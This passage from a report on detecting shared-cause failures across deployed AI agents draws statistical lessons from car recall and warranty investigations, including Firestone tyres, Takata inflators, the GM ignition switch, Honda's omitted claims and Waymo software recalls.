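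All these values have sampling error because the record contains only three bursts. At q = 0.1, the earlier bootstrap interval of 0 to 0.035 becomes 0 to about 0.36. The table also doesn't account for the possibility that customers report bursts more readily than isolated failures. If they reported all 27 burst failures but only a tenth of the others, 33 of 330, there were 357 failures in total and ρ is only about 0.004.

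The same 60 records are compatible with a ρ anywhere from 0.004 to 0.30, depending on how the reports came about. Publishing one corrected value would hide the choice of q, whereas a reader who knows how the provider collects its reports can use the table to pick the most plausible row. The provider can narrow the range by searching the logs of all 200 customers for the worst day alone, which means examining 200 customer-days instead of 10,000. This search would show directly whether 14, 70 or 140 customers had failures. Because customers may have been unusually ready to complain that day, the provider should then check a few ordinary days before applying the same q to the rest of the record.

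## What car recalls and warranty statistics teach

Car safety regulators have evaluated incomplete failure reports for decades. Millions of people drive copies of the same car, much as an agent's customers run copies of the same agent, and investigators must work out from the reports whether the failures share a cause. Unlike most outsiders who study agents, the investigators know how many cars of each model exist. They have also made serious mistakes, which later audits and lawsuits documented in unusual detail.

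### From complaints to a recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects. It receives more than 6,000 complaints a month from vehicle owners, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers also file *early-warning reports*, which Congress authorised in the TREAD Act of 2000 after a wave of fatal tyre failures. Every quarter, most large manufacturers report how many vehicles of each model and year they have made and every claim that a defect killed or injured someone. They also report counts of warranty claims, complaints, property damage claims and technical reports from the field.

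Screeners remove complaints unrelated to safety, such as poor upholstery, and look for similar cases among the rest. In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and found that 32,482 needed further review.

Investigators then rate each suspected defect on a grid of severity against frequency. Frequency is the rate, not the raw count, of incidents that appear to share a fault and a consequence. In NHTSA's generic version of the grid, a fault that could kill without warning enters the red zone at the second of five frequency levels, while a fault that causes only minor injuries stays out of it at every level.

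A formal investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for its own records. If the records don't settle the matter, engineers test parts and may ask other manufacturers for comparable data. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually start one first. In 2019, NHTSA opened only 37 new investigations and processed 966 recalls.

### What evidence is enough

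No fixed failure rate triggers a recall. The test under US law is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* states that the agency doesn't need a set number of reports before it investigates. NHTSA's lawyers told auditors at its parent, the Department of Transportation (DOT), that to force a recall the agency must show severity and either frequency or a root cause. The DOT Office of Inspector General published the audit as *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015).

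This is a sensible rule for agents too. If an agent deletes files at three customers and engineers trace all three deletions to one faulty tool, the provider should act, although three failures are far too few to estimate ρ. If the cause is unknown, the provider has to rely on how often failures occur, and the clustering tests become much more important.

In practice, NHTSA staff applied stricter and less consistent standards. The head of the screening division wanted to know a problem's severity, frequency and root cause before he would propose an investigation, while the office's director thought the root cause unnecessary. The office declined to investigate headlamp failures despite about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow. It turned down 32 of the 56 proposals about cars and other light vehicles in 2013, and recorded no reason for 18 of those 32.

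About 70 per cent of the investigations by NHTSA's defects office in 2011 and 2012 ended in recalls. This high rate could reflect good judgement, or the office may have opened only the cases it expected to end in recalls. Evaluating a screening rule therefore requires looking at the cases it rejected as well. NHTSA has since reorganised the office, but in 2023 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that it was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

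### Failures by production month

Manufacturers look for bad batches by sorting warranty claims by the month in which they built the cars. Suppose a manufacturer counts the claims for one part at the end of June, and that every car went into service at the start of the month in which the factory built it:

| Production month | Cars | Months in service | Car-months | Claims | Claims per 10,000 car-months |
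|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 30 | 5.0 |
| February | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 24 | 4.8 |
| March | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 | 24 | 15.0 |
| April | 12,000 | 3 | 36,000 | 19 | 5.3 |
| May | 12,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 12 | 5.0 |

The March cars fail three times as often as the others, but this is visible only in the last column, because January has the most claims and March has the same number as February. At the other months' rate of 5 per 10,000 car-months, March would have had 8 claims. The chance of 24 or more claims at that rate is about four in a million, which is too small to be explained by the manufacturer having looked at five months.

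Dividing by the number of cars alone would make the January cars look three times as bad as the May cars, just because they have been on the road three times as long.

The same method would work for agents, with versions in place of production months and customer-days in place of car-months. A new version that has run for a week at a few customers may have a high failure rate but few failures so far.

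### Cars that have not failed yet

Of the 10,000 January cars, at least 9,970 have had no claim. Leaving them out would make the part seem to fail far sooner than it does. The cars that failed did so after about three months on average, but only because no car has been observed for more than six. Counting all the cars gives 5 claims per 10,000 car-months, or one failure per 2,000 months of use. Statisticians call the cars that haven't failed *censored*, meaning their failure times are unknown but must be later than the last observation. Each censored car adds its months in service to the denominator.

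The calculation so far assumes that a car is equally likely to fail at any age. If the part wears out, an older batch will have a higher rate without being any worse. The analyst should therefore compare cars of the same age:

expected claims for a batch = Σ h(a) × n(a)

Here n(a) is the number of cars in the batch that the manufacturer observed in their a-th month of service, and h(a) is the claim rate at that age for cars from other batches. A batch is suspicious if its actual number of claims is well above this sum. For an agent, the age could be the time since a customer installed it, because new customers often make mistakes that experienced ones avoid.

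Claims also arrive late. If half of June's claims reach the manufacturer only in July, the May cars will show about 9 claims instead of 12, and their rate will look a quarter lower than it is. The January cars will lose only about 8 per cent of their claims. The newest batches therefore tend to look the safest, which is dangerous when one of them is faulty. Counting June's car-months at half weight corrects for the delay. The May cars then have 18,000 car-months, and 9 claims give the correct rate of 5.0.

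Finally, warranty claims don't capture failures that happen after the warranty ends. A common US warranty lasts three years or 36,000 miles. If someone drives 24,000 miles a year, that warranty runs out after 18 months, so the claims from older cars come mostly from people who drive little. The analyst should remove each car from the denominator when its warranty expires and, if possible, compare cars by mileage as well as age. Agent records can have a similar gap. Customers who cancel after a bad failure stop reporting, and those who remain may be the ones whose tasks suit the agent best.

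### Firestone tyres and the Decatur plant

In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of them still on the road, because the treads could come off at speed. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. When the recall began, the agency had received only about 300 reports of failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illinois Firestone Plant Torn by Labor Tension, Tire Recall*. That is one report for every 48,000 tyres. Yet of the tyres made at the Decatur, Illinois, plant in 1995, owners had returned one in 400 under warranty for tread separation. Krueger and Mas (2002) report this figure in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* and note that it is too low, since some tyres were no longer under warranty when they failed.

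Krueger and Mas investigated whether a bitter labour dispute at Decatur from 1994 to 1996 had contributed to the defects. Every tyre carries a code for its plant and week of production, so they could sort 2,597 damage or injury claims by plant, production year and tyre age. They also knew how many tyres each plant had made. Tyres made in Decatur during the dispute were 9 per cent of production but about half of the tyres that failed.

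Four years after production, these tyres had led to at least 15 times as many claims per tyre as those from other plants. But Decatur might always have made worse tyres, or 1994 to 1996 might have been bad years everywhere. Krueger and Mas therefore compared the change at Decatur with the change at two other plants, adjusting for production volume, age and tyre type. On this comparison, the dispute raised the number of claims by a factor of about 4.4. The larger ratio may also reflect differences that the dispute did not cause, so anyone judging a published estimate for agents should check which comparison it uses.

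They also found more variation between groups of tyres than independent failures would produce. To measure it, they used

α = [1/(n − k)] × Σ (y − ŷ)²/ŷ

where y is the number of failures in each of n groups, ŷ is the number their model predicted and k is the number of quantities the model estimated. This is the dispersion index again, except that each count has its own expected value. Allowing for the extra variation roughly doubled the margins of error on many of their estimates. Anyone who compares failure rates between agent versions should make the same allowance, because a few large bursts can make one version look much worse by chance.

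Sorting complaints by the month the tyres were made showed a pattern that sorting by year alone would have hidden. The pattern didn't fit well with the obvious explanation that inexperienced replacement workers had made bad tyres. Complaints were low for tyres made in early 1995, when replacement workers were building many of them. They were high for tyres made in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions, and highest for those made around the beginning of 1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side.

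Laboratory tests gave some independent support. When Firestone ran tyres at rising speeds until they burst, those made in Decatur during the dispute failed about 17 miles sooner than otherwise expected for that plant and period. Heat, load and pressure were the same for all the tyres, so differences in climate or cars could not explain the gap. All of these tyres still met the standard for their speed rating.

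Krueger and Mas call their evidence circumstantial and admit that some unknown factor could have changed at Decatur in the same years. According to Quality Magazine, Firestone accepted that the plant had produced a disproportionate number of the problem tyres but denied that labour conflict was a factor. The location of the fault is therefore much more certain than its cause. A provider may need only the location to start with, because it can withdraw a faulty version before it understands the fault.

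### Takata inflators and failures years apart

Takata's air bag inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Some had manufacturing flaws and came from identifiable production dates. Others had passed every production test and still became dangerous after years on the road. *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, a chemist's review of the research for NHTSA, explains that moist air seeped into these inflators and repeated heating and cooling opened pores in the propellant. In a crash, the damaged propellant burned too fast and burst the steel housing.

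Tests of more than 220,000 inflators showed that the danger depended on the local climate, the inflator's age, its seals and the type of car. A computer model of the moisture gave these times until an inflator of the worst-performing type might rupture:

| Climate zone | Years until risk | Examples, in years |
|---|---|---|
| A, hot and humid | 6–9 | Miami 8.3, Houston 9.0 |
| B, intermediate | 10–15 | Phoenix 11.8, Washington 12.6 |
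| C, cooler and drier | 15–25 | Detroit 14.5, Denver 19.1 |

In the most humid region, ruptures of this type first appeared in the field in the ninth year, which fits the model well. Blomquist cautioned that researchers still had to check how well the model handled differences between cars.

A weakness of ρ is that it can be low even when failures have the same cause, as with Takata's airbag inflators. An inflator explodes only when a crash sets it off, and crashes in different places are mostly unrelated, so the dates of the explosions would look almost independent and ρ for a daily window would be close to zero. The pattern appears only when the analyst sorts the failures by age and climate.

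Agents can have faults of this kind. If a login credential expires 90 days after each customer installs the agent, customers who installed on different dates will see their agents fail on different dates, and a test for same-day clustering will find nothing. Counting from the installation date would put all the failures on day 90. The clustering tests are therefore worth repeating with other measures of time, such as days since installation or session length.

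Investigators also learned much from inflators that had not yet failed, by removing them from cars and testing them. A provider can similarly save the settings of customers who have had no failures and run test tasks on a copy. But the tests have to reproduce the conditions that cause failures. The industry's standard stress tests missed the Takata problem because their hot phase dried out the propellant. Companies can also falsify test results. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in January 2017 after doing so repeatedly, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018).

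### How investigators missed the GM ignition switch

Starting in February 2014, General Motors recalled 8.7 million vehicles because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths and 229 for injuries.

NHTSA had received reports of the defect since 2003. By the time of the recall it had 9,266 complaints from owners of these models, about 15,600 technical field reports and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. Many of these probably concerned other problems, but some described the defect exactly. In 2005, for example, an owner wrote that her car had switched itself off three times and that a service manager had reproduced the fault by touching the keychain with his knee.

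Part of the problem was that people had filed reports of the same defect under different categories. Manufacturers had to choose from 24 codes for vehicles that can have more than 15,000 components. GM filed one employee's account under engine problems, another under electrical problems, and a bulletin under steering. NHTSA's contractors filed a complaint about the switch under headlights.

Splitting reports like this can easily hide a cluster, and reports of agent failures are just as easy to split. Suppose that three codes normally get two reports each a month, and that one defect adds nine reports in a single month. If all nine have the same code, that code gets 11 reports, and a count that high would occur by chance about once in 120,000 months. If the nine are spread evenly, each code gets five reports, and a count that high occurs by chance in about 5 per cent of months.

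A more basic flaw in NHTSA's statistical tests was that the office had not consistently worked out what results to expect without a defect, so it couldn't tell a real signal from random variation. The dispersion index and pair ratio need the same chance baseline.

NHTSA staff also failed to connect the evidence they had. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper wrote in a report on a fatal crash that the ignition switch might be why the air bags had not inflated. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, and neither recorded the link. Later that year, a screener proposed an investigation, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel turned it down, partly because an investigator had found a complaint rate similar to that of comparable cars. The auditors concluded that staff did not properly understand when the air bags were supposed to inflate.

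From 2012 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA 13 air bag field reports that the auditors thought might involve the switch. NHTSA reviewed only one before the recall, mainly because GM had changed its file format and the screening software could not open the new files. Nobody noticed the problem until after the recall. A provider that screens incidents automatically should therefore count how many reports come in and how many its software reads.

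### The claims that Honda left out

Automatic screening doesn't help if the manufacturer doesn't send the reports. In October 2014, a manufacturer admitted that it had left about 1,700 claims of death or injury out of its early-warning reports. The DOT Office of Inspector General did not name the company, but the Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies it as Honda.

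NHTSA officials knew that the company reported less than similar manufacturers, and in late 2011 or early 2012 two employees phoned to ask about inconsistencies. The company never fully explained them, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company came forward itself. NHTSA's director of defect investigations said the agency relied on the "honor system". It could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so to check early-warning reports.

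Among car manufacturers, as among AI vendors, the company that reports least can look safest. An incomplete report is also harder to detect than a missing one. A regulator could compare each company's count with those of similar companies, and with lawsuits, insurance claims and customer complaints that the company doesn't control. A low count may mean a safe product, so the comparison can only show where to inspect. The inspector general recommended regularly checking whether manufacturers' data were complete.

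### One software version in a whole fleet

Robotaxis are closer to AI agents than ordinary cars are, because one company operates the fleet and can change the software remotely. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis that had trouble recognising closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. According to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), NHTSA said all the recalled vehicles had the fault.

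Waymo later resumed freeway trips, but more of its vehicles entered construction zones. In November 2026, California barred them from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the United States. On 19 November it filed two further recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. It had already updated the software for the second, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

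AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives figures from the filings. The recalls appear to cover all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If every vehicle was in use every day, the rate was about one incident per 16,000 vehicle-days. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, but calculating it requires the number of freeway trips.

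Vehicles that share a fault therefore don't necessarily fail at the same time. Every vehicle had the software, but only those that came to a closed lane could fail. Even the three incidents on 9 November are weak evidence of clustering. At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, the chance of at least one day with three or more in a 40-day period is about 6 per cent. The cluster would be explained if the three vehicles met the same road closure, but the next day's incidents might again be unrelated.

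A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Many Waymo vehicles stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its vehicles treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many vehicles sent requests at once that the responses were delayed.

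The power cut was a common cause, and the queue for help added contagion because each request delayed the others. Testing one car at one dead traffic light would not have revealed the problem. An agent that asks a person to approve risky steps has the same weakness if many customers depend on the same few reviewers. To test for it, a provider has to simulate many customers' agents asking for approval at once.

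Federal crash reports are of limited use for measuring either pattern. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems, but they don't have to report a vehicle that stalls at a junction or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions from the eleven closed-lane incidents, so a researcher who used only crash reports would have missed them all. NHTSA also warns that the data don't account for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, and that several companies may report the same crash. Companies have been able to keep the software version confidential, although it is the most useful field for finding a shared fault.

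Recall filings do cover incidents without a crash, but they can come late. The collision that led to the hand-signal recall happened on 8 May 2026, more than six months before Waymo filed, so filing dates are as unsuitable for clustering tests as disclosure dates.

### Checking whether a remote repair worked

Owners of ordinary cars have to take them to a garage for a recall repair, and many never do. Waymo can repair its whole fleet remotely, but the repair may not work. In late 2025 it updated all its vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that recall a year later, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

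This shows that the update didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced the failure rate. The period after the update was about a year, and Waymo may have driven far more miles in it than before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 10 incidents in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses before the update and 20 in 10,000 afterwards. Two thirds of the incidents would then have followed the update, even though it had reduced the failure rate by 80 per cent. Calculating the real change would require knowing how many stopped school buses the vehicles encountered before and after the update.

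The effect of a remote repair can also be harder to measure when the repair is fast, because if the whole fleet updates overnight, no vehicles still run the old software for comparison. Waymo's hand-signal update took from mid-September to early November, according to AutoSpies, so the company could compare vehicles with and without it on the same days. An agent provider can make the same comparison during a staggered update.

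### What agents can borrow from cars

The most useful practice to copy is probably recording exactly which product failed. Krueger and Mas could trace a tyre to its plant years after it failed because the plant code was on the sidewall. But only 1,076 of the 5,189 complaints in NHTSA's tyre data had complete information, and they had to fill many gaps with values from similar tyres. A provider can automatically record an agent's model, instructions and tools for every task. It should also keep old versions working so that they can be tested after a later complaint.

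Early-warning reports would be easy to adapt. Each quarter, a provider could report how many customers used each version, how many tasks they ran and how many failures of each type it recorded, including zeros. The AI reporting laws adopted so far mostly require accounts of serious incidents, without these denominators. The Honda case strongly supports giving the regulator the power to inspect a provider's records, and using it. The GM case shows that someone with the right technical knowledge also has to read the descriptions, because codes and statistical tests can miss what an owner has explained in plain words.

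Methods for analyzing car failures rely on designs that stay the same for years. The reports on the GM switch covered more than a decade, during which the affected cars had the same kind of fault. An agent may change several times in a quarter. With three models, four sets of instructions and five combinations of tools, there are 60 possible versions. The 60 failures among the 200 hypothetical customers would then average one per version, too few to show that any version was bad. It is better to compare one component at a time and to look for bad combinations only when there are many more failures.

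Agents also do much more varied work than cars. Suppose two versions of an agent both fail once in 1,000 file edits and once in 100 database changes. Customers ask version A for 10,000 edits and 1,000 database changes, and version B for 1,000 edits and 10,000 database changes. Version A will have about 20 failures and version B about 101, in the same number of tasks. Version B looks five times worse only because its customers gave it harder work. Car analysts have a similar problem with mileage and climate, but they can measure both fairly well. A provider would first have to sort tasks into types of similar difficulty, which is difficult because customers keep finding new uses for their agents.
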